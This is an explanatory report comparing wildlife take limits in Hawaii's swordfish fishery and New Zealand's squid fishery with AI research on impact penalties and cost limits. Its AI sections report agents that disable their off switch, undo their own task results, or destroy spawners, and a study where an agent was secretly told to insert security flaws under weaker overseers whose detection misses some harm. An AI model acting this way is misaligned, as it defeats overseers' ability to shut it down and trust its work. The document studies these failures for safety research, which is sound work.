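| 2004 | 16 | 17 | The fishery reopened |
| March 2006 | 16 | 17 | The fishery reached the loggerhead cap and closed |
| November 2011 | 16 | 17 | The fishery reached the leatherback cap and closed |
| November 2012 | 26 | 34 | The agency raised both caps |
| May 2018 | 26 | 34, then 17 | A court settlement closed the fishery and halved the loggerhead cap |
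| March 2019 | 26 | 17 | The fishery reached the loggerhead cap and closed |
| September 2020 | 16 | None | The agency lowered one cap and removed the other |

The 2018 closure began with a lawsuit. The Turtle Island Restoration Network and the Center for Biological Diversity sued in 2012, lost in the district court and won part of their case on appeal in December 2017 (Civil Beat, 2018). The appeal court found that the government had not justified its conclusion that the fishery would not jeopardise loggerheads. By the time the parties settled, the fleet had reached 33 of its 34 permitted loggerhead interactions, according to a press release from the fishery's management council in Samoa News' *Closure of Swordfish fishery underscores Sea Turtle management success*. The settlement cut the cap to 17. The fleet reached the new cap by March the next year (NOAA Fisheries, *Temporary Closure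 of the 2019 Hawaii Shallow-set Pelagic Longline Fishery*, 2019) and lost most of that year's fishing.

A fleet-wide cap gives each boat only a weak reason to be careful, because the seventeenth turtle closes the fishery for every crew, including those that have caught none. The Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council (2019), which helps write the fishery's rules, complained that the caps, while preventing take above the limit, provided no early response when interactions began to rise.

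The 2020 rule set limits on each fishing trip to address both problems. A boat that catches two leatherbacks or five loggerheads must stop fishing, return to port and stay there for five days. With travel time, the boat goes at least seven to ten days without fishing, and the conditions that brought turtles and hooks together may pass in that time. A boat that reaches a trip limit twice in a calendar year cannot do any more shallow-set fishing that year. The next year, it has an annual limit of two leatherbacks or five loggerheads, depending on which limit it reached.

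Some evidence supported limiting interactions on individual trips. In 2018, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service, 16% of trips accounted for 58% of the loggerhead interactions. The agency's scientists calculated that a limit of five per trip would have cut that year's interactions by 30%, even without allowing for captains trying harder to avoid turtles. Conservationists objected that the limits were too high and would let a few careless boats do a lot of damage. Others wanted annual caps on each vessel. The council had already rejected those, siding with the longline industry, as Environment Hawai‘i's *Longliners Chafe at Draft Measures to Protect Endangered Sea Turtles* reported.

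The North Pacific loggerhead population was about 340,000 and growing by 2.3% a year, so the agency's rule removed the fleet-wide hard cap and kept only a review trigger of 36 interactions, the number in the take statement. The western Pacific leatherback population was about 175,000 and shrinking by 6.1% a year. Its take statement predicted up to 21 interactions a year, including three deaths, but the agency set the fleet-wide hard cap at 16, which the Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council (2020) described as a cut of roughly 25%. The fishery would therefore normally close before it reached the level at which the agencies had to consult again.

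The loggerhead trigger is much looser. The agency expected an average of 15.6 interactions a year and set the trigger at 36 so that the fleet would have a less than 5% chance of exceeding it in any one year. This avoids reviews after years that are high only by chance. But if the average rose by half, to about 23, most years would probably still end below 36.

The timing of the change was also awkward, although the National Marine Fisheries Service had a scientific case for dropping the cap and had proposed doing so months earlier. By 8 September 2020 the fleet had had 13 loggerhead interactions, four short of the old cap, and the busiest part of the swordfish season was about to start. The Service skipped the usual 30-day delay and put the new rule into effect at once, because otherwise the fishery would probably have had to close.

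### The dispute over the leatherback cap

The government may abolish the cap on leatherbacks next. The Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council (2025) asked it to do so in September 2025. The council argued that boats had released every captured leatherback alive, that about 80% of them survive afterwards, and that a closure disrupts the supply of fresh swordfish. It also said that the fishery had reached 16 leatherbacks only once in 20 years. NOAA Fisheries' *Hawaiʻi Shallow-set Longline Fishery Interactions with Leatherback Sea Turtles* lists annual counts of 16 in both 2011 and 2014, although the cap was 26 in 2014 and the fishery stayed open.

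The fact that the fleet rarely reaches the cap is a weak reason to remove it, because such a cap costs the industry little in most years. A better argument for removal is that the cap makes almost no difference to the species. In response to critics of the 2020 rule, the National Marine Fisheries Service cited a model in which the leatherback population died out around 2110 with the fishery and around 2115 without it. The agency called the difference inconsequential, because by then it amounted to less than one nesting adult, and warned that such long projections are unreliable. However, the model assumed the fishery's full expected take every year, so it is evidence of the fishery's overall effect but not much evidence of how bad an uncapped year could be.

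Closures can also move harm elsewhere. The same agency acknowledges that when the swordfish fishery closes, boats often switch to deep-set gear and fish for tuna. They leave a fishery with an observer on every trip for one where, in 2026, most trips have none. Buyers may import more swordfish from foreign fleets. The industry says those fleets catch more turtles, but the agency found too little evidence to conclude that Hawaii's fishery changes how many turtles are caught abroad.

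In July 2026, Piñeiro Soler, the head of NOAA Fisheries, listed removing the leatherback cap and the penalty for a second trip limit among the agency's priorities in *Reducing Burdens on Domestic Fishing and Increasing Production*. In August, Inside Climate News' *NOAA's New Priorities Put Profits Ahead of Marine Protections* described the cap as still in force. The cap is a condition of the fishery's 2019 biological opinion, so to remove it the agency has to deal with that document as well as the fishing regulations. The fleet had recorded eight leatherbacks by 27 May 2026, half its annual limit.

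### Sea lions and an assumed death rate in New Zealand

New Zealand instead relied on estimated deaths in its squid fishery around the Auckland Islands, the main breeding ground of the New Zealand sea lion. Sea lions follow squid into trawl nets and can drown there. From the early 1990s, ministers set a limit on sea lion deaths for each season, but for many years a large share of tows had no observer. The fisheries ministry therefore estimated deaths by multiplying the number of tows by an assumed death rate, which in the late 2000s was a little under six sea lions per 100 tows. The season closed when the estimate reached the limit, regardless of how many bodies observers had seen, so the limit on deaths was in effect a limit on tows.

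The calculation became harder when boats began to fit exclusion devices, metal grids that block a sea lion's way into the end of the net and steer it towards an escape hole. The ministry applied a discount to the assumed death rate for boats using an approved device. It raised the discount to 35% and later to 82% as its estimate of how many sea lions survived improved. For example, if the limit were 60 deaths and the assumed rate were six deaths per 100 tows, a fleet without the devices could make 1,000 tows. A 35% discount would raise this to about 1,540 tows, and an 82% discount to about 5,560. The assumption about sea lion survival would therefore allow more than five times as much fishing under the same limit.

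Observers saw far fewer dead sea lions after the devices came in, but there was a dispute over what had happened to the others. They might have swum away unharmed, but some might have drowned and dropped out through the hole, or hit the grid and died later from the injury. Meanwhile, the number of pups born on the islands fell from about 3,000 in 1998 to about 1,500 in 2009. Robertson and Chilvers (2011) reviewed the possible causes of the decline and considered the effects of fishing among the more plausible ones. Research for the ministry modelled the force of collisions with the grid and found a low risk of serious head injury, and Hamilton and Baker (2015) reviewed the evidence and concluded that the devices worked. Disease also killed many pups, which makes it hard to infer the number of unseen deaths from the size of the population.

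With a fixed rate, nobody can lower the official count by hiding bodies. But a careful captain gets no credit for killing fewer sea lions than average, and the count is only as accurate as the data behind the rate. New Zealand has since relied more on direct observation. Its plan from late 2019 set a limit of 52 deaths and called for observers on at least 90% of tows.

### Do agencies know when a limit is reached?

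In Hawaii, the annual leatherback count has never exceeded the cap in force, from 2004 to the latest figures in 2026. The fishery is small, every trip has an observer, and reports arrive while the boats are still at sea. A small overshoot is still possible because the agency has to confirm the count and publish a notice before a closure takes effect.

Records for other projects have been much worse. The US Government Accountability Office (2009), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Fish and Wildlife Service followed up its section 7 consultations in western states. In 40 of the 64 files that called for monitoring reports, the auditors could not account for all the reports. For most species, the Service also had no systematic way to add up the take it had authorised. Officials said they had a heavy workload and often put new consultations ahead of chasing old reports.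 The audit is 17 years old, so it is poor evidence of current practice, but it shows that a system of limits can run for decades without anyone knowing how many projects kept to them.

The agencies also rarely refuse a project at the start. *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision of the US Endangered Species Act* (Malcom and Li, 2015) analysed 88,290 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded between 2008 and 2015. None of them stopped a project or forced extensive changes because of jeopardy to a species or damage to critical habitat. Developers may have adjusted their plans early to avoid trouble, or the Service may have been too lenient. Either way, most of the protection had to come from the conditions attached to approved projects, and the auditors found that the Service was failing to track those conditions.

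Some developers avoided the incidental take process. Eubanks (2015), in *Subverting Congress' Intent*, argues that the Fish and Wildlife Service sometimes gave them recovery permits, which Congress had created for scientific research that helps a species. These permits involve less public comment and environmental review. Eubanks is a partner at a law firm that brings environmental cases, and his article argues against the practice using selected examples, so it does not establish how common the practice was.

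Outsiders have often enforced the law instead. The ESA lets private citizens sue over violations, and conservation groups obtained both the spotted owl ruling and the 2018 closure in Hawaii through the courts. Such suits depend on public records and on groups with the money to bring them. In its 2025 letter, the Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council also asked for changes to the citizen-suit provision to reduce the risk of litigation against US fisheries.

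## How does alignment research measure side effects?

Agent harm has no natural unit. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, have tried to work around this with impact measures, which are formulas that score how much an agent changes its environment, or changes what it could still do there, compared with a baseline. A harm budget could deduct the score of each action from the agent's allowance. Researchers did most of this work between 2016 and 2020, in small simulated worlds.

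### Why an agent ignores what its reward leaves out

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as many points as it can from a reward function. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest route. The robot will learn to knock the vase over, because a faster trip earns more points and breaking the vase loses none. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes an earlier warning by Amodei and colleagues that such an agent might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" in its task.

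Subtracting points for broken vases would not stop the robot from scratching the floor or running over the cat. Nobody can list everything that an action should leave unchanged, a difficulty related to what AI researchers have called the frame problem since 1969. A ban on all irreversible actions also fails, because some tasks require them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of breaking eggs to make an omelette.

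### Reward minus a penalty

Most proposals subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

total reward = task reward − λ × deviation from baseline

The task reward is the points the designer already gives the agent for doing the job. The baseline is the state of the world used for comparison, and the deviation measures how far the actual state is from it. λ (lambda) is the number of points the agent loses per unit of deviation. With a suitable λ, the reward for making the omelette is larger than the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the penalty for breaking the vase is larger than the few points the robot saves by walking through it. If λ is zero, the agent ignores side effects, and if λ is very large, its best option is to do nothing.

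The deviation measures change, whether or not the change is harmful. Some versions penalize mending a window as much as breaking one, so the task reward has to outweigh the penalty for changes the user wanted.

### Which baseline?

Researchers have mainly used three baselines. The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did until the last step, then done nothing for that step.

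Krakovna and colleagues test these baselines in toy worlds with a conveyor belt. In one, the belt carries a vase towards the edge, where it will fall and break. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps.

A few invented details make the arithmetic visible. If nobody touches the vase, it breaks at step 5. If the agent takes it off and then puts it back, it breaks at step 7. For the first two baselines, the deviation is 1 at every step where the vase is intact in one world and broken in the other. For the stepwise baseline, the agent instead pays once for each action that changes whether the vase will eventually break. λ is 2. The table gives the agent's total points, first when the vase has nothing to do with its task and then when rescuing the vase is the task:

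| Baseline | No vase task: leave it | No vase task: take it off | Rescue task: take it off | Rescue task: take it off, then put it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | −32 | 0 | 50 | 22 |
| Inaction | 0 | −32 | 18 | 46 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | −2 | 48 | 46 |

With the starting-state baseline, an agent that leaves the vase alone loses 2 points at each of the 16 steps in which the vase is broken. To avoid this penalty, the agent takes the vase off the belt, although nobody asked it to. The same penalty leads to unhelpful behavior in a second toy world from Krakovna and colleagues, where the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer and the agent takes the sushi away. They call it interference when an agent stops changes that it did not cause.

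The inaction baseline removes that incentive but creates another. If the agent had never acted, the vase would be broken from step 5 onward, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation for 16 steps and the agent ends with 50 − 32 = 18 points. If the agent collects the 50 points and then puts the vase back, the deviation lasts only two steps and it ends with 46. Undoing the good that the task achieved in this way is called offsetting.

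With the stepwise baseline, the agent loses 2 points for the rescue and would lose 2 more for putting the vase back, so it leaves the vase where it is safe. But this only works if the penalty accounts for later effects. If an agent places a vase on a moving belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase falls, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it. Researchers address this by simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, starting from both the actual state and the baseline state, and comparing the two futures. This requires a good model of the environment.

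Doing nothing can also be a bad default against which to measure side effects. If a car's software does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes, so an agent at the wheel would not be penalized for spilling the passenger's coffee, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, add that such an agent might conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive action.

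People sometimes want an agent to offset the effects of its own actions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The ordinary inaction baseline does give the agent a reason to close the door, because the vase would be intact if the agent had never left the house.

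The group favoured the stepwise baseline in 2018 but, for this reason, recommended the inaction baseline in 2020. To prevent the bad kind of offsetting, it suggested rewarding results that last. In the belt example, suppose the agent earned its 50 points only if the vase was intact at the end. Putting the vase back would leave the agent with −4 points instead of 46, while keeping the vase safe would still earn 18.

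The baseline determines what counts against an operator's harm budget. If an agent deletes a file that a scheduled clean-up would have removed the next day, the loss counts indefinitely under the starting-state baseline but for only one day under the inaction baseline.

### Relative reachability

The simplest way to measure deviation is to check whether the agent could still return to the baseline. If it could not, the score is 1. Breaking one vase therefore scores the same as breaking a hundred, so after the first irreversible step the agent gets no additional penalty for further damage.

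Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, asks how many states of the world the agent has put out of reach:

RR = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Here s is the current state, b is the baseline and the sum runs over all N possible states x. R(s, x) is 1 if some series of actions leads from s to x, and 0 otherwise. Taking the maximum with zero prevents states that have become easier to reach from cancelling out the losses. In a discounted version, R is γⁿ for a state n steps away, with γ just below 1, so the penalty also counts states that have become slower to reach.

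In the paper's example, a room contains two vases and so has four possible states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. While both vases are intact, the agent can reach all four states. Once it breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach two of the four, so RR is 2/4, or 0.5. If it also breaks the second, it can no longer reach three of the four, and RR rises to 0.75.

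The score grows with the damage, but breaking a second vase adds only half as much as breaking the first. A third would add half as much as the second, because the formula counts combinations of objects rather than individual objects. If operators were charged by this score, one whose agent had already done a lot of damage would pay very little for more.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) measures side effects with a second score that the agent never sees. In one of its gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds of square cells, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one for every step. A box blocks the way. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can't get it out. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box sideways and could push it back later. The hidden score equals the visible score, minus 10 points if the box ends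 up in a corner. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the short route earns 45 visible points and a hidden score of 35, while the long route earns 43 on both.

The short route scores 45 points and the long route 43, so a penalty changes the agent's choice only if it takes over 2 points more from the short route. A penalty based only on whether the agent can return to the starting state does not do this. Even if the agent pushes the box sideways and back again, it finishes on the other side of the box, so both routes get a penalty of 1 and the penalties cancel whatever their weight, λ. Suppose instead, for illustration, that the penalty is the share of states put out of reach, applied once at the end, and that this share is 60% for the short route and 20% for the long one. The long route is then better when 43 − 0.2λ is greater than 45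 − 0.6λ, which is true for any λ above 5.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues' *Conservative Agency* measures the agent's ability to pursue other goals instead of the states it can reach. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which need not have anything to do with the task. The penalty is the total change in how well the agent could achieve them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

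total reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) ÷ scale(s)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. The baseline is stepwise inaction. Dividing by the scale, which is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, nothing), keeps the penalty from depending on the units used to score the goals.

Suppose an agent has three auxiliary goals and could still earn 10, 8 and 6 points towards them if it does nothing. If it pushes a box into a corner, it could earn 10, 3 and 6. The penalty is the total change, 5, and the scale is the total for doing nothing, 24, so the ratio is about 0.21. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the agent's reward falls by 0.14 points.

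The formula also explains Turner and colleagues' observation that, in most of their gridworlds, the agent never finishes its task if λ is greater than 1. Reaching the goal in these gridworlds earns 1 point and ends the episode. The agent can then no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, so the penalty equals the scale and the agent is left with 1 − λ. This is 0.33 at the default setting, but negative if λ is greater than 1.

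The auxiliary goals can be random. In one gridworld, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. The researchers think this works because damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. A broken machine, for example, hampers every goal that requires it, including goals nobody thought to write down.

The vertical bars in the formula mean that it penalizes gains in the agent's ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalize it.

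### Future tasks and low-impact AI

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for being able to carry out a later task in the same environment. The task is to bring about a state drawn at random from all those someone might want. If the agent breaks the vase, it loses the bonus for every later task that involves the vase.

On its own, this bonus would also lead the agent to grab the sushi, since a later task might need it. The method therefore compares the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing so far. The bonus depends on how many steps each would need to complete a later task, and uses the larger number, so the real agent gains nothing by keeping open an option that would have disappeared anyway. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a world without chance events, no behaviour earns a larger bonus than doing nothing, which rules out interference.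 They leave the case with chance events as an open problem.

Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) proposes using a large number of variables to compare the world with one in which the AI was never switched on, and penalising the difference. Naiff and Goel's *Low-impact agency* (2023) still described a formal definition of low impact as elusive.

### Experiments in gridworlds

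Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent that were advanced for 2017, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each of their gridworlds. Both learned to collect the visible reward but did badly on the hidden score in worlds like the one with the box. The researchers expected this because neither agent had a mechanism for avoiding side effects.

In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of the three baselines with several deviation measures, scaling the results so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the harmful one. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 in the sushi world because the agent took the sushi. With the inaction baseline, discounted relative reachability scored 0 in the vase world because the agent put the vase back. A measure that checked only for a way back to the baseline scored 0 in the box world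 with every baseline. Relative reachability and attainable utility did well in all three worlds with the stepwise baseline.

The way the researchers chose λ makes the method look better in these results than it would in practice. For each penalty and each world, they tried eight values and kept the one that performed best on a score that the agent could not see. The developer of a real agent has no such score. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful, which makes it likely that early mistakes are on the cautious side.

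Turner and colleagues ran their own comparison in five gridworlds. Attainable utility preservation passed all five tests. Relative reachability failed two because its agent disabled its off switch in one world and put a rescued vase back on the belt in another. An agent with no penalty failed three. However, the version of attainable utility preservation that passed every test had a perfect model of its world and could look nine steps ahead, and a version that had to learn without a model disabled the off switch.

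The future-tasks experiments give an idea of how the methods scale. With exact calculations, the agent caused no side effects in worlds with one or two boxes, but with three boxes the computer ran out of memory. A neural network that approximated the calculation could handle three boxes, and the agent then caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 without the bonus.

### SafeLife

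Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to test these ideas in a less predictable world. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies at every step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. Fragile green patterns nearby do not affect its reward, but a careless move can set off changes that destroy them. To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley run the world with and without the agent and calculate how far they would have to move the living green cells to turn one result into the other.

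They also trained agents with a simple penalty for each cell that differed from its starting state. In worlds that were otherwise still, a λ of 1 gave a reasonable compromise, although the agents still did a lot of damage. With larger values, the agents tended to do nothing and never finished. The penalty worked much worse in levels with spawners, which create new cells at random. As in the sushi problem, but on a larger scale, it gave agents a reason to destroy the spawners so that nothing new could appear.

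Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. Their earlier gridworlds had dozens of states and SafeLife has billions, so they could not assign random points to each state. They trained a neural network to compress the agent's view into a single number and used that number as the only auxiliary goal. The table compares the result with an agent trained in the same way without a penalty:

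| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Create patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns among spawners | 39% | 11% higher |

This is the best evidence that a penalty can reduce damage without anyone specifying what to protect. But the reductions were uneven. In the second and third tasks, the simple penalty for changed cells prevented more damage than the method did, but it also reduced reward more. The agents in these four tests were scored on the levels where they had trained, although in a separate test on the easiest task, the method still reduced side effects when every episode took place on a new level. Turner and colleagues were surprised that one auxiliary goal worked so well and that four or eight worked worse,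 and they could not fully explain either result.

### Language-model agents

Very little research applies impact measures to today's agents, which mostly run on language models and act on inboxes, databases and websites. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) gives a likely reason: the measures require someone to observe the state of the environment, and nobody can fully observe the open-ended environments where advanced agents work.

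Researchers have instead reused parts of the older work as tests. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents the gridworlds to language models as text. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures empowerment, roughly an agent's control over its future, to evaluate what agents can do rather than to penalise them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) finds that most work on side effects in language-model agents consists of benchmarks or of guards that check actions at run time. *HarvestBench* (2026) is a recent example of such a benchmark.

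The clearest exception comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. In their method, a main model scores the possible actions for usefulness. Several weaker models, the overseers, then score each action and also a cautious default action. The penalty is the sum of the differences:

penalty = Σ |qᵢ(action) − qᵢ(default)|

This has the same form as attainable utility preservation, but qᵢ is now the opinion of overseer i instead of the agent's ability to achieve a goal. λ also changes as the agent works. The user sets a target rate of harm, α, and after each step

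new λ = old λ + η × (harm − α)

where η controls the size of the adjustment. With η at 0.1 and a target of 10%, one violation raises λ by 0.09, and nine steps without a violation lower it by the same amount. The agent therefore settles at about one violation in ten steps.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting someone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, the average results were:

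| Setting | Avoidable violations | Points in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 15%, violations fell by about 40% and the model lost no points. The violation rate also stayed close to the target in a coding test in which the researchers secretly told the agent to insert security flaws into some of its work.

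The method requires feedback after each step on whether harm occurred. In the game, the researchers used further calls to Sonnet 4.5 to detect violations, so the count depended on the judgement of the same model that was playing. Overman and Bayati prove that random errors and limited delays in the feedback weaken the guarantee only slightly. Harms that are never detected, however, can push the true rate well above the target. If an operator detected only 30% of violations, as in the earlier example of carcasses under wind turbines, a target of 5% would hold the detected rate at 5% and let the true rate reach about 17%. Overman and Bayati also say that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run average, and that it needs a default action that does no harm.

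### Objections and replies

Any impact measure depends on how its designer describes the world. If the description of a room with two vases includes only the first vase, the agent can break the second without penalty. Likewise, a measure that only counts the files in a folder would not change if an agent overwrote their contents. Leike and colleagues made this objection to the early proposals, including Armstrong and Levinstein's, which depend on which variables the designer chooses and how the designer measures distance between states.

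Krakovna and colleagues propose giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback. Turner and colleagues point out that their own method does not need a list of states, only estimates of how well the agent could achieve some goals. But those estimates also depend on a description of the world. In SafeLife, when the researchers replaced the number produced by the trained network with a random summary of the screen, side effects fell by 48% in the task with spawners but only slightly in the other tasks.

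Impact measures can also penalise useful change. A user who hires an agent to reorganise a chaotic archive wants a large impact, and a measure that penalises gains in ability will penalise much of the improvement. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. Turner and colleagues see it as a trade-off for an agent that accepts being switched off. They also note that their agents in SafeLife sometimes earned more reward with the penalty than without it. However, the agent stopped moving when they raised the penalty weight, λ, far enough.

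*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a way to protect usefulness directly. The designer decides how much task reward the agent may give up, and the agent then looks for the least harmful plan within that allowance. If the best plan earns 100 points and the allowance is 10, the agent chooses the least harmful plan that earns at least 90. That plan may still do serious damage, and the paper describes the approach as unsuitable where safety is critical. Limits on expected cost instead cap the harm and let the task reward vary.

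The most important objection for a harm budget is that these measures score what the agent could still reach or achieve, and a person may lose something that affects neither. Suppose an agent sends a false rumour about an employee to the whole office. Her colleagues now believe something untrue and her career may suffer, but the agent can still open every file and complete every task, so its score may hardly change. Turner and colleagues concede a narrower version of this objection in their SafeLife paper. They say that an agent's distant effects may not show up in its auxiliary values, and they leave the problem to future work.

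Designers could add auxiliary goals that represent people's interests, such as keeping everyone in the office accurately informed. Causal definitions of harm go further by measuring harm against how the affected person would otherwise have fared. Either way, someone has to decide whose interests count and how to describe them, which impact measures were meant to avoid.

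## How do impact penalties, cost limits and take limits compare?

An impact penalty reduces an agent's reward when it causes side effects, but doesn't cap them. If the task reward is large enough, the agent's best plan is to do the damage and accept the penalty. A take limit caps the amount of harm, and nobody has to decide what each animal is worth. Reinforcement learning has a similar limit, called a cost limit, and researchers have worked out in some detail how it affects an agent's behaviour.

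### A limit on expected cost

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task as a set of states, the actions available in each, the chances of moving between states and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a separate cost for each step and a limit, d:

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

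*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) argues that designers may find it easier to state cost limits than to build safety into the reward. Its example is a factory robot arm that could damage the plant or hurt people nearby while it learns to assemble a product. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit, so designers would not have to measure lost files and misdirected emails on the same scale.

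Suppose an agent can work carefully, earning 80 points and causing 2 units of harm per job, or quickly, earning 100 points and causing 12. If average harm is limited to 5 units per job, the best policy is to work quickly on a random 30% of jobs. This earns an average of 86 points per job and causes an average of 5 units of harm.

Algorithms often find such policies by turning the limit into a price, in what mathematicians call the Lagrangian form:

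expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

The algorithm raises λ while harm is above the limit and lowers it while harm is below. In the example, λ settles at 2, because working quickly brings 20 more points for 10 more units of harm. λ is therefore the extra reward the agent would gain if the limit rose by one unit. With a limit of 6, the agent would earn 88 points. With a limit of 12 or more, it could always work quickly, and λ would be zero.

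The formula looks like an impact penalty, but with a cost limit the designer chooses d and the algorithm finds λ. A designer using an impact penalty chooses λ and then finds out how much harm results. In 2026 experiments by Overman and Bayati, whose method adjusts λ to meet a target rate of harm, λ rose as the limit tightened. In one text adventure game, the highest λ averaged 0.49 with a target of 15% and 0.82 with a target of 5%.

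An agent can exceed its limit many times while the algorithm is still searching for λ. Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation to reduce this problem. At each update, the algorithm uses data from the current policy to estimate the reward and cost of similar policies, and picks the best one whose estimated cost is within d. It also limits how much the new policy can differ from the old one, since the estimates are reliable only for small changes.

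Achiam and colleagues prove a worst-case bound on how far an update can overshoot the limit:

overshoot ≤ √(2δ) × γ × ε ÷ (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the largest allowed change in the policy, γ is the discount on later costs, and ε measures how much the new policy's choices can change the expected cost in any one state. With δ at 0.01, γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.1, the bound is 140 units, which is too loose to be reassuring if d is 5. The method kept simulated robots close to their limits in the original experiments, but a cautious regulator would need more than the proof.

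### An early impact budget

Impact-measure research had a budget of its own in 2018, when Turner proposed the first version of attainable utility preservation in a post called *Towards a New Impact Measure*. The agent's task is worth between 0 and 1, and it maximises

task value − penalty ÷ (N × impact unit)

The impact unit is the penalty for a tiny reference action, such as running a device that makes one paperclip. The task is worth at most 1 and doing nothing scores at least 0, so the agent will not start a plan whose expected penalty exceeds N units. Past penalties continue to count against the agent until the end of a long period, and the post suggests 100 years.

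In one of the post's examples, N is 1 and the impact unit is 0.5. Knocking over a bucket to paint the floor has a penalty of 0.25, so the agent scores 1 − 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5 and does it. If the agent is 95% sure that a person is about to switch it off, disabling the switch has a penalty of 0.95. Dividing that by 0.5 gives a scaled penalty of 1.9, which is more than any task could be worth.

Turner suggested starting with a small N and raising it only until the system became useful, but conceded that greedy people could abuse this. Doubling N doubles the total impact the agent can have but halves the penalty for each unit, so a larger budget also gives the agent less reason to be careful within it. Turner's later papers with colleagues used a weight, λ, with no budget.

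### What an average hides

A limit on expected cost treats very different agents alike. Suppose agent A causes one unit of harm every time it runs, while agent B causes none in 99 runs out of 100 and 100 units in the other. Both average one unit, so both meet a limit of 1. Stricter kinds of limit tell them apart:

| Limit | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm of at most 1 | Passes | Passes |
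| At most 5% of runs above 1 | Passes | Passes, with 1% of runs above |
| Average of at most 1 in the worst 5% of runs | Passes | Fails, with an average of 20 |
| At most 1 in every run | Passes | Fails |

The second row is a chance constraint. It doesn't depend on the size of the breach, so agent B would pass even if its bad run caused a million units of harm. The third row uses conditional value at risk, which does depend on size.

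*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows how widely harm can vary under an average limit. In its toy example, the agent can go left as often as it likes, earning one point and causing one unit of damage each time, or go right and finish. If the agent has no memory and is limited to an average of 5 units of damage per run, its best policy is to go left with probability 5/6 at every step. It then causes no damage in about 17% of runs, more than 5 units in about a third, and at least 20 in about 2.6%.

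Language models can have a similar problem, which Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They count a response as safe if its cost is zero or less, so a very safe response that scores −10 can offset an unsafe one that scores 5 in the average. They started with a model whose average cost was already within the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer, but training with a penalty for each unsafe response did.

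*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) nevertheless limits the average across responses, on the grounds that a limit on every response makes training brittle because it depends on the worst case. Peng and colleagues partly agree. They doubt that anyone can find a model that is safe on every prompt, so their method penalises unsafe responses but doesn't guarantee that there are none.

### Limits that hold on every run

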